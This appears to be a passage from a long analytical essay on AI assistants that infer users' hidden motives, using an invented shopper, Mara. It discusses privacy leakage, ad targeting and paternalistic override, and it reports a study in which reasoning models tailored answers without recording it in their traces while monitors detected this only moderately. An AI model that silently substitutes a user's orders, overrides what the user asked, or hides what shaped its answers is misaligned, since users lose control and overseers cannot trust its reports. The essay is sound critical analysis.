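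Agents also give information away when nobody is trying to extract it. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented users. The agents received background on each user, only some of which the task required. For example, a user who needs glucose test strips may also have recently divorced. An agent can disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on products for divorced people. Across 1,080 runs, unnecessary disclosures occurred with every combination of agent software, model and website.

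Agents reportedly disclosed five times as much through clicks and other actions as through typing, but that ratio comes from one agent on Amazon and covers only details it revealed outright (905 disclosures against 182). The totals are 950 and 507 when they include hints that an observer would have to interpret. Filtering what agents type would therefore miss many disclosures, but the factor of five is not a general rule, since the same agent disclosed more by typing on eBay. The model that counted the hints had a list of the unneeded details, so it may have spotted some hints that a website would overlook. The agents ran on GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which are now old models.

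In a small test with 13 invented users, telling an agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 59% to 86%. Removing the unneeded details beforehand worked better and also improved the agent's shopping, raising the success rate on one set of Amazon tasks from 82% to 100%.

Roh and colleagues conclude that privacy and usefulness go together, while Li and colleagues found that they conflict. The conclusions differ because the tasks differ. An agent buying test strips doesn't need to know the user's marital status, so removing that detail doesn't affect the purchase. An agent choosing a restaurant for a vegetarian needs to know about the person's diet, and its choice will reveal that information. Mara's assistant doesn't need her gap model to buy a kettle, and an operator could keep the record out of such errands entirely. The record would be harder to conceal when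 the assistant is helping her resist late-night offers.

### Adverts based on conversations

Operators can also deliberately use intimate information for commercial purposes. On 16 December 2025, Meta (2025) began using people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and adverts. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see adverts for hiking boots. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but they can keep their chats from being used for personalisation only by not using the AI (MacRumors, 2025). Meta left the EU and the UK out of the initial rollout.

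*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Meta's revised policy covers what people tell its AI about others as well as about themselves. If a friend asked the AI how to stop Mara from shopping whenever she has a bad day, Meta could collect a theory about Mara's motive that she had never heard.

OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries, including 31 in Europe according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature*. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see adverts. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system matches adverts to the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats, memories and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. Users can turn personalisation off, and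 those on the Free plan can avoid adverts by accepting lower limits. OpenAI says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

Personalised adverts are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, because OpenAI's EU privacy policy makes them depend on consent (Cornelißen, *ChatGPT-Werbung*, 2026). Generic adverts don't require consent, and can use the current chat, the user's location, the type of device and the time of day. Mara's message about an awful shift, sent at 23:00, contains most of the information a blanket seller would want. If timing matters more than a profile for impulsive purchases, this may be enough to reach her when she is weakest.

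Meta says it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics to show people adverts. OpenAI doesn't place adverts near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics. These rules protect people who discuss such topics openly, but they may do less for someone whose motive is inferred from harmless subjects such as late shifts, blankets and a savings goal, which are on neither list.

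OpenAI also says that advertisers never receive chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. This protects Mara, because no shop gets a file on her. But advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product might be relevant. If a lender describes conversations about running out of money before payday, it can infer that anyone who clicks through to its website has probably had one. OpenAI promises guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make such inferences less certain.

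The companies' terms focus more on who receives information than on what it is used for. Under contextual integrity, a conversation that Mara started to get help with saving may be used for a purpose that conflicts with that goal, even if none of it leaves OpenAI.

### Accurate and inaccurate entries

A true inference harms people by exposing or exploiting something real about them. Cuthbertson mentions online casinos that offered free spins to problem gamblers. Such an offer is harmful because the casino is right about the recipient. A person who hasn't acknowledged the motive also loses the chance to come to terms with it before others know.

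A false inference about Mara exposes nothing, but it can still harm her if people treat her as someone she isn't. If a lender wrongly believes that she spends to relieve distress, it might refuse her a mortgage, and she would be unable to explain the decision because she had never seen its basis. The mistake can also spread when later inferences build on it or outsiders recover it from the assistant's behaviour. She may find it hard to disprove, because no document can show that she lacks a motive.

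Greater accuracy reduces the harm of misdescribing people but not the harm of exposing them. If the earlier detector's list of distress shoppers leaked, it would expose 180 people and misdescribe 980. Raising the detector's specificity to 99% would cut the number misdescribed to 98, but the leak would still expose 180 people.

Those 180 people would be worse off on the improved list. Most flags on the original list were wrong, so anyone on it could plausibly say the system had made a mistake. That denial would be much less convincing once most of the flags were right.

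Keeping the list secure protects both groups as long as the security holds and the operator doesn't misuse the list. Not making the inference protects them more reliably, and may limit the assistant less than it seems. For example, the assistant can offer to hold Mara's late orders until morning using only her savings goal and the times of her purchases, without inferring why she shops.

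## Acting on an inferred motive against what the user asked

An *override* means acting on an inferred motive or interest instead of what the user asked for. If an assistant held Mara's late orders until morning without her agreement, it would be overriding her request, even if it recorded almost nothing about her. An override needn't involve exploitation, because the operator may gain nothing and sincerely want to help.

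### Two directions and three means

Suppose Mara tells her feed to hide home-decorating videos, but it keeps showing them because she has always watched them to the end. The feed is putting her impulses ahead of her request. If she orders a blanket and her assistant delays the order because she is saving for a flat, the assistant is putting what it assumes is her better self ahead of her request. Both systems treat her request as something she doesn't really mean.

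How a system departs from a request matters as much as the direction of the departure. In a *silent substitution*, the system does something other than what the user asked, without telling them. *Added friction* makes the requested action slower or more awkward, but still possible. In a *refusal*, the system openly declines.

| Means | Towards the impulse | Towards a supposed better self |
|---|---|---|
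| Silent substitution | The feed shows Mara the same kind of video from other channels | The assistant orders a cheaper blanket and lets her think it is the one she chose |
| Added friction | The app moves the "hide" button into a submenu | The assistant asks her to confirm the order again in the morning |
| Refusal | The app tells her she can't hide this category | The assistant tells her it won't place orders after 22:00 |

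Some evidence suggests that feeds don't do what users ask. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, Mozilla Foundation, 2022) studied 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension to reject YouTube videos. Compared with a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube, the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The buttons may simply be badly designed, but YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics, because this could create echo chambers. An operator can therefore claim to be acting for the user's own good even when it overrides the user's request in favor of their impulses.

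Silent substitution is the hardest to correct because Mara can't object to a change she doesn't notice, and the operator may then count her silence as approval. A little friction leaves the decision with her. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) counts an intervention as a nudge only if people can avoid it with little effort or expense. A second tap would meet that condition, but a long form would not. How much a refusal constrains Mara depends on her alternatives. She can still buy the blanket on the shop's website, but she couldn't if the assistant controlled her only bank account.

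### The argument for override

The argument for overriding someone for their own good has four premises. For the blanket, they are:

1. Mara has a true interest that her order doesn't express.
2. The assistant can identify that interest.
3. Acting on it will leave her better off.
4. The gain outweighs her loss of control.

Sometimes all four are plainly true. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, and almost anyone can guess what he would do if he knew. Mara, by contrast, knows what the blanket costs and how much she has saved. The assistant would have to rely on a claim about what she would choose if she were rested or understood her own motive.

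### Whether there is a true interest to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute the first premise in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the shell causes the person's mistakes, so an economist who corrects for them should recover what the agent wants. Infante and colleagues find no support in psychology for assuming that a consistent set of preferences would remain after the correction.

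Their example builds on a cafeteria in *Nudge*, where the order of the dishes influences what people take. They imagine a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control. He might still want the cake more when it is at the front of the display, without making any error of reasoning. In the same way, a perfectly rational Mara might care more about comfort at 23:10 and more about the deposit on Sunday afternoon. The assistant would then have no hidden preference to discover, and by delaying the order it would favor her Sunday preference over the one she had at 23:10.

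On this view, people can still make mistakes. Mara might misread the price, or she might herself regard her late orders as lapses. The objection is to assuming that a single true preference always underlies inconsistent choices.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to judge people's welfare without assuming an inner agent. They compare a person's choices across different circumstances, such as the time of day or the order of the options. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If Mara never pays £50 for a blanket when she could get it for £35, we can judge the cheaper offer better for her without a theory of her motives.

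But if she buys blankets at night and turns down the same offer in the morning, the method doesn't rank either buying or saving above the other, so it gives no answer in the kind of case where an assistant might consider an override. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst disregard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Tiredness alone isn't such evidence, since a tired person can know exactly what she is buying. Ignoring every choice Mara makes after a late shift would assume the conclusion the analyst was trying to reach.

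### Identifying the interest and improving on her choice

Even if Mara has a settled interest, an assistant can't identify it from her behaviour alone, because the same orders fit many combinations of wants and mistakes. The gap model's confidence score of 0.7 is the estimated chance that she is seeking comfort, not that she will regret the blanket. If she would regret half of her comfort purchases and none of the others, the chance of regret is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. An assistant that stopped her because it treated the 0.7 as her chance of regret would overestimate that chance by a factor of two.

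The third premise needs a standard for "better off". Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves", which rules out an assistant that cancels the blanket because its designers disapprove of the purchase. But Mara may judge differently on Sunday, at 23:10 and a month after the purchase. Waiting for her later judgement doesn't fully solve this, because the override can influence it. She may be glad of the extra £35 only because the blanket never arrived and she forgot about it.

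The standard is also hard to apply when the user doesn't know about the motive. To find out what Mara thinks of being protected from comfort shopping, the operator has to tell her that it suspects her of it. A silent substitution avoids that conversation, so the operator can claim that she would approve without asking her.

There is some evidence that friction changes behaviour. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied 280 people using an app that puts a short pause before distracting apps open. Users gave up on opening the distracting app 36% of the time. Because they had installed the pause themselves and chosen where it applied, the result is good evidence that friction can help people who want it, but little evidence of how it affects people who have it imposed on them. Someone who resents the delay might buy the blanket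 elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price.

### Weighing the gain against the loss of control

An assistant's confidence matters less than what it does with it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that stopping an order Mara would regret is worth 10 to her, and that blocking an order she would stand by costs her 10. Refusal also costs her 5 in lost control, whether or not she would have regretted the order. If *r* is the chance of regret, the net value of refusing is:

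10*r* − 10(1 − *r*) − 5

Holding the order until morning is milder. Suppose that she then drops every order she would have regretted, that a day's wait for a blanket she does want costs her 2, and that the loss of control costs only 1. The net value is:

10*r* − 2(1 − *r*) − 1

| Chance of regret | Refusing | Holding until morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.35 | −8.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.155 | −11.9 | −1.1 |

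The last row uses the earlier distress-shopping detector's share of correct flags and assumes that everyone with the motive would regret the purchase and nobody else would. Refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of regret is above 75%, while holding is worthwhile above 25%. But the case for holding is fragile, because if Mara went ahead in the morning with half of the orders she would later regret, holding would leave her slightly worse off at a 35% chance of regret.

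The values are invented, and people will disagree most about how much weight to give the user's loss of control. Some of the harm is practical. Users often know things about their own preferences that an observer with the full log doesn't, so taking the decision away from them wastes information. They also lose chances to learn from their mistakes. Small losses add up if an assistant overrules someone several times a day, and an operator that gets used to overruling people for their own good can start doing it for its own benefit. Someone who thinks adults have a right to make their own mistakes would reject the whole calculation, because it lets a large enough gain override that right.

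Overriding a user's request is likely to do more good than harm when it would prevent a large and irreversible loss. If Mara were about to transfer her entire deposit to a scammer, holding the payment for a few hours would be a minor inconvenience and might save money she had worked years to earn. Like the man on the bridge, she would also be unaware of the danger. Most of the strong cases for override are like this, and they don't require inferring the user's hidden motives.

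### Following instructions also takes sides

A defender of override can reply that obedience isn't neutral either. On Sunday, Mara asked the assistant to help her save, and at 23:10 on Tuesday she asks it to order a blanket. If it always follows the latest instruction, it favors what she wants when she's tired over her plan to save, which also benefits the shop that timed its offer for the end of her shift. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar point about a cafeteria, where the food has to be arranged in some order and every order influences what people eat.

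This reply refutes the claim that literal obedience keeps a system out of the user's inner conflicts, but it doesn't follow that the system should resolve them. An assistant can mention the savings goal and then place the order if Mara still wants it. This gives Sunday's request some weight and leaves the decision to her. A fixed rule also has an advantage over judging case by case which Mara is the real one, because she can learn the rule, plan around it and ask for a different one.

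Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), arguing that a person can identify with each of her choices as she makes it, even if they don't fit together, and that what matters is her opportunity to choose. On this view, an assistant serves Mara by keeping both the savings plan and the blanket available. The view fits less well when someone asks for help removing options.

### Asking in advance to be stopped

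Suppose that on Sunday Mara tells the assistant to make her wait until morning if she orders anything inessential after a late shift. When it delays her blanket order on Tuesday, it is following her instructions. She has told it which of her conflicting wishes should prevail, so it doesn't have to infer that.

People want such arrangements, and some benefit from them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% accepted. After a year, savings at the bank had risen 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

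But people can also misjudge which commitments will help them. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied another savings product in the Philippines, in which customers promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose, but 55% of customers defaulted and paid the penalty. So a request made in a calm moment is not always wiser than the behaviour it is meant to control. Mara could ask for a rule so strict that she gives up on the assistant, just as the gym members signed up for more exercise than they ended up doing.

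The case is hard when she withdraws the request. At 23:10 on Tuesday, she tells the assistant to forget what she said on Sunday and order the blanket now. This may be the impulse she wanted protection from, but she may also have changed her mind about saving, or her heating may have failed. If the assistant obeys at once, Sunday's request will have achieved nothing. Refusing would hold her to a wish she has withdrawn, and could leave her cold overnight if her heating has failed.

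Much depends on whether Mara said on Sunday how she could withdraw the rule. She might have asked that any change wait until the next morning, that essentials be exempt, and that the rule end on a set date. GAMSTOP, the British scheme through which people bar themselves from online gambling, is stricter. Users choose an exclusion period of at least six months and can't cancel it early. That is easier to justify for gambling, because a relapse can be ruinous and nobody urgently needs to gamble.

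If she said nothing about withdrawal, the assistant should normally follow the newer instruction, perhaps after reminding her once. To refuse, it would have to conclude that she doesn't mean what she is now saying. It would then be overriding her based on an inference, even though an advance instruction was appealing because it made such an inference unnecessary.

### What developers tell their models

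OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that bear on these cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to overriding a user's request. In that passage, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism.

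OpenAI says the model should help the user reflect. If someone might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can point this out. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, Mara's assistant could mention her deposit, but it couldn't cancel the blanket because it expected her to thank it later.

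The model may still use what it knows about a person to fill gaps in a request. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the manual in which someone wants help comparing job offers. The model can consider that the person earlier asked for predictable hours, provided that it states this assumption and lets them correct it, which would rule out silently substituting the assumption for what they asked.

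Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several principles support the same answer. The angry email has this weakness, since most people would welcome a warning before sending one. The example also leaves open how often an assistant may remind Mara of her deposit before the reminders become pressure.

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more direct about agents that act on a user's behalf. The user and the assistant agree on a scope, which can include a spending limit and the points at which the assistant must ask for approval. The assistant must stay within that scope even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. It may push back against a request that seems to harm the user, but it must respect the user's final decision.

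The 2025 text also had a rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from a source with equal authority, so Mara's withdrawal on Tuesday would cancel her Sunday instruction. A binding commitment would need the support of someone with more authority than the user, such as the developer of a savings app. In a similar example from the text, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints and not solutions, and it keeps giving hints when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. According to Mowshowitz, the order of authority is essentially the same in the current version. Mara could therefore get an assistant that holds her to her commitment only by choosing a product built to do so, and its developer would then control how she could withdraw.

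Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to consider a user's immediate request, deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, and to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Claude should not serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, but should not be paternalistic either. If a user wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the constitution generally favours their autonomy. Claude should say so openly when it declines a request, and should not do something other than what the user asked for unless the user wants that.

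Under either company's document, an assistant would probably handle a £35 blanket the same way, briefly mentioning the deposit and then placing the order. The documents might lead to different behavior in a long relationship, where concern for Mara's long-term wellbeing gives Claude more reason to raise a pattern she hasn't asked about. Raising it could help her, but it also depends more on an accurate gap model.

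Such documents describe intentions, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as described. It also acknowledges that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so a separate system that decides when to send Mara notifications could push her towards an impulse while the model itself followed every rule. The company also commits to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, someone has to decide which of Mara's hours were beneficial, and they can't do that from session length alone.

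### Rewarding models for finding unstated preferences

Some researchers are training models to infer what users want beyond what they say. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who doesn't want to share their real-time location but asks for a way to keep their family updated. A model that takes the request literally might suggest a service that automatically shares a location pin on arrival. This technically complies, but the user may want to decide for themselves what their family knows. A log of arrivals would also create a new privacy risk.

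The researchers built 3,000 scenarios, each pairing a preference with an ambiguous question. A language model played a panel of experts who reasoned about what the user wanted, and another model criticised and scored each step of the reasoning. A *reward model* then learned to produce such criticisms and scores. Finally, the model in training wrote five responses to each question, and the training made steps more likely if they scored above the group average and less likely if they scored below it.

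On 300 test scenarios, a language model judged that 76.3% of responses from the model trained with the new method showed a deep understanding of the user's preferences. The untrained model scored 49.3% when told to reason step by step, but it scored 75.0% after fine-tuning on good examples alone, about four fewer responses out of 300 than the new method. The judge also flagged 32.3% of the new method's responses as potentially misleading, compared with 30.7% for a standard reinforcement-learning method. In a separate test, human raters gave the new method an average of 3.92 out of 5 for alignment with the user, and the best alternative 3.86.

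None of this shows that the model can identify real people's unstated preferences. The users in the training scenarios were invented, so no real person could correct the panel's misreadings. Language models both supplied the interpretations and judged the results, and they may tend to favor the same plausible-sounding motives. If Mara were in one of these scenarios, a response that gently attributed the blanket to her bad shift might score well even though her heating had failed.

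The method doesn't directly teach a model to override requests. In the location example, a better answer still respects what the user said but interprets it more carefully, and the tests count invented preferences as errors. The risk arises when the deeper preference conflicts with the request, because a model rewarded for looking for motives behind requests may do so even when the user meant exactly what she asked for. Training could counter this by including many scenarios in which the model should follow the literal request. A better test would use real requests and ask the people who made them, separately, whether the model had understood them correctly and whether they wanted it to act on that understanding.

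## Showing users what has been inferred about them

Users can't correct an inference they have never seen, or take precautions against a motive that only the operator knows about. Showing users their gap models may therefore help protect them, but how much depends on what the operator shows, whether it is true, and whether users can act on it.

### Four things an operator can disclose

Mara's operator could tell her four different things about the entry on her late-night shopping:

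| Disclosure | What Mara might read | Risks it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| An inference exists | "We draw conclusions about your motives from your purchases" | Profiling |
| What it says | "You shop for comfort after late shifts" | Profiling and exploitation |
| The evidence for it | Eleven late orders and a message about her manager | Override, and profiling based on a mistake |
| How the operator used it | "We sent you this offer at 22:40 because your shift had just ended" | Exploitation and override |

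If Mara knows only that the operator infers motives, she can stop using the assistant, but she can't judge whether she needs to. If she sees what the operator inferred, she knows what a lender could learn about her and which evenings to be careful on. If she sees the evidence for the inference, she can notice what is missing from it, such as the shop's late-night sale. She would learn that the operator had timed an offer, or quietly replaced the blanket she chose with a cheaper one, only from an account of how it used the inference.

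Listing a user's inferred motives on a page also lets anyone who picks up her phone read them. The employee who plans to leave her husband might be safer if her assistant told her that it had made a sensitive inference and showed the details only after she entered a password.

### How people react to seeing inferences

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that shows people what a language model can infer from their ChatGPT histories. It adapts the general user model, the system that turns screen activity into statements about a person. The tool took up to 100 recent conversations from each participant, extracted facts from their messages, and drew inferences that went beyond those facts. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it. In the paper's illustration, a user wants help with a sick-leave note and mentions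 that she can still hand over a client's work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

The tool produced about 411 inferences per person. Each of the 18 participants chose one to rate from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, and the tool added the one it ranked most sensitive from the rest of each category. This gave each participant 12 inferences to rate, except one who had 11, for a total of 215.

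Participants rated their comfort with the inferences at 3.97 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. This high average is more reassuring because the tool had picked half of the inferences for their sensitivity. Still, 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. Afterwards, their average ratings were 4.33 for "interested", 1.72 for "afraid" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant compared the experience to reading a journal.

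Comfort was lowest when an inference both felt like a violation and came as a surprise:

| Participants' reaction | Inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, and 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and inferred a habit from a single request.

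Participants considered another 15 inferences accurate but were uncomfortable with them. These included one about legal records and gender identity and others about unpublished research. Participants also objected when an inference didn't match the reason they had used ChatGPT. One had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business" and didn't want the system to record an interest in acting. In 23 cases, participants considered an inference accurate but saw no value in the system having it.

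Participants were much less comfortable with other companies using the inferences than with the AI platform using them. Their average comfort was 3.75 with the platform using an inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it to target adverts, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on the participant's behalf. Even the nine participants with strong privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the platform. Participants were more comfortable with the platform using an inference when it seemed more useful, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers.

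Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. The distinction matters for an assistant that carries adverts. OpenAI doesn't give advertisers users' chats, but it can use those chats to choose adverts. A user may accept OpenAI having their chats but still object to it using them for that purpose.

The study is good evidence that people can find such a tool interesting, but poor evidence of how common that reaction is. The participants were American, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models daily. They had also agreed to upload their chat histories, which people who distrust AI companies would be less likely to do. Even if the sample had been random, 14 people out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55% to 91%. Participants also saw the statements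 in a research tool, and they might have felt differently about finding them in a company's files.

The results provide even less evidence about unacknowledged motives. "Surprise" meant that participants hadn't expected the system to make the inference, not that they had learned something new about themselves. One participant reacted to the inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows," so she was apparently already aware of it. Participants also judged accuracy themselves, so the study would have counted a correctly identified motive as a mistake if the participant denied it.

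### What ChatGPT shows its users

Monteiro and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users read and delete stored memories. ChatGPT's newer memory system shows why reading those memories may not reveal what an assistant has inferred. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations, revises it over time, and can pick up what the company calls implicit preferences. In its modest example, someone who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions without asking.

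ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary is incomplete. It can leave out minor details, anything "unsuitable for the summary", and information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. A delicate inference about a user's motives might well be left out for this reason, although it is the kind of detail the user would most need to see.

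A separate feature, Sources, can appear below a personalised answer and list items that contributed to it, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email from a connected account. OpenAI says Sources may not show every factor. If ChatGPT recommended a blanket to Mara, Sources might list her message about an awful shift, but she would have to guess how that message had led to the recommendation.

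The summary therefore shows users some of what has been inferred, and Sources shows some of the evidence for it and how it is used. OpenAI doesn't describe a confidence score for each statement in the summary or a link from each statement to the chats behind it. Monteiro's tool had both. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but then they depend on the model to report it correctly.

OpenAI's older memory system kept a list of separate memories, and some users can still switch back to it. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on the company's forum, argues for keeping that list because a summary can rewrite or merge exact entries. Merging also makes inferences harder to check. A user who sees only the final wording, such as the general user model's "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", can't tell at which step the system added the judgement. In Europe, she could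 use her right of access to request the underlying records.

### Why a model may not report what it used

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *reasoning trace*, may show whether an assistant used an inference about the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to see whether their traces record such use.

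The models answered contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings. This was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, notes or browsing history, from which the model had to infer those leanings. The researchers put the same text either in the user's own message or in the result of a *tool call*, which an assistant uses to fetch stored records.

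They then measured how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the user's preference. For all 15 models, this share was highest when the user's message contained a plain summary and lowest when a tool returned raw material. Across both kinds of evidence, the share was between 8 and 77 percentage points higher for user messages than for tool results, depending on the model.

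The researchers also measured unrecorded tailoring as a share of all the answers they analysed, including those that didn't match the preference. For example, if 50% of answers match and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30%. When the raw material came from a tool, the rate was about 25% for two of the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, at the lower of their two reasoning settings.

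This condition was the least transparent and the closest to Mara's situation. Her assistant fetches receipts and old messages and infers from them that she shops for comfort, a motive she doesn't state in her request for a blanket.

Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the difference in unrecorded tailoring between user messages and tool results on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, most of the narrowing came from more unrecorded tailoring with user messages, so the smaller difference didn't mean these models had become more open. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't remove the difference either.

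Gema and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as an outside monitor to rate how much each answer seemed tailored to the user. It did only moderately well, with a detection score of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting the monitor read the trace as well as the answer helped slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the preference came from a tool.

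The models may have a habit of commenting on what the user says and not on what a tool returns, so these results don't show that they were hiding anything. Some answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence, although the researchers left out cases in which the model took a firm side without any evidence about the user. Language models judged both the traces and the answers, and a second judge gave somewhat different rates but the same overall pattern. The preferences concerned politics, ethics and expertise, so it is an extrapolation to assume that traces would be equally unreliable about motives.

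An operator has better ways to find out what its system used. It can log every record the assistant retrieves, which shows what records the assistant had available but not whether they affected the answer. To test that, the operator can run the same request several times with and without the gap model and compare the answers. If Mara's assistant recommends the blanket equally often in both cases, the inference probably made no difference. The operator would also need logs from any separate software that decides when to send her an offer, because the assistant's reasoning wouldn't cover that decision.

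### When the disclosure changes the person

People who learn what has been inferred about them may change to fit the inference. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied adverts that companies target using people's online behaviour. When people realise that a marketer has inferred something about them, the advert can act as a *social label*, a statement about what kind of person they are. In four studies, people adjusted their view of themselves to fit the label, which affected whether they intended to buy the product and other behaviour related to the label.

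In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, the effect depended on people knowing that the advert was based on their browsing history. A rule requiring operators to say "you are seeing this because of your activity" could therefore strengthen the influence it is meant to expose.

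The effect also required the label to have a plausible connection to what the person had done. This rules out wild guesses, but not a wrong motive that fits the facts. Mara does order things after late shifts, so "you shop for comfort" would seem plausible to her even if late evening were her only free time. If she came to believe it, she might order something for comfort after the next bad shift. The operator would then record another late order and become more confident in an inference that was false when she first saw it.

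People may resist an unflattering label more than one that calls them environmentally conscious, so the effect could be weaker for motives they would rather not have. The effect could also help Mara if the label were "You are someone who is saving for a home," because she chose that goal herself.

Users' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student the same personality sketch, presented it as the result of their own test, and found that they rated it as highly accurate. "You sometimes look for comfort after a hard day" would fit nearly everyone, so it could be true of Mara without explaining any of her purchases.

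This may have inflated the accuracy ratings in Monteiro and colleagues' study and in the earlier tests of the general user model. A simple check would be to mix in inferences about other people. If participants accepted 77% of the inferences about themselves and 60% of those about a stranger, most of the apparent accuracy would come from statements that fit many people. Operators can also make inferences specific enough for users to check. For example, Mara can check whether she orders more after shifts when her manager shouts at her than after quiet ones, and she could find that she doesn't.

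### Knowing about an impulse and resisting it

Even an accurate disclosure may come when the user can't act on it. In the two-system model of the video feed, Mara can end up worse off when she underestimates how moreish the content is. She can avoid this by staying away if she learns the truth before she opens the app. Once she has had enough but is still scrolling, knowing the truth doesn't help by itself, because system 1 responds only to the next video. A message at that point would have to interrupt her, as a break reminder does.

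The experiment with manipulative shopping agents is weak evidence that noticing manipulation doesn't always prevent it. More participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had a list of manipulation tactics, but harmful shifts were about as common as without the list. The evidence is weak because the tactics may have made the agent both more persuasive and more obvious, so participants who noticed may still have resisted better than those who didn't.

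When users of companion apps said goodbye, manipulative replies kept them chatting but also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. Awareness of manipulation may therefore have more effect on whether people use a product than on how they respond in the moment.

A direct test would be to randomly assign users to receive no warning, a warning on a calm day, or the same warning just as they are about to buy. If only the last group bought less, the interruption would matter more than knowing the motive. The warning could then be as simple as "wait until morning?", without mentioning a motive.

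### A trial of telling people about their motives

There is some evidence that learning about one's motives can help, at least when people also get help acting on what they learn. Roch, Rösch and Schultheiss (2017), in *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments*, analysed data from 74 German students. The students wrote stories about pictures, which a coder scored for power, achievement and affiliation motives. They also described a personal goal in each area and rated their commitment to it.

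The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. A control group of 27 received nothing until the study was over. A feedback group of 25 attended a two-and-a-half-hour session and learned whether each of their motives and goal commitments was high or low. They also recalled a peak experience for each motive, to connect the scores with their own lives. The remaining 22 had a longer session, with exercises for bringing goals and motives together. For example, a student with a weak affiliation motive and a strong achievement motive who wanted to spend more time with a friend might arrange to play badminton with the friend.

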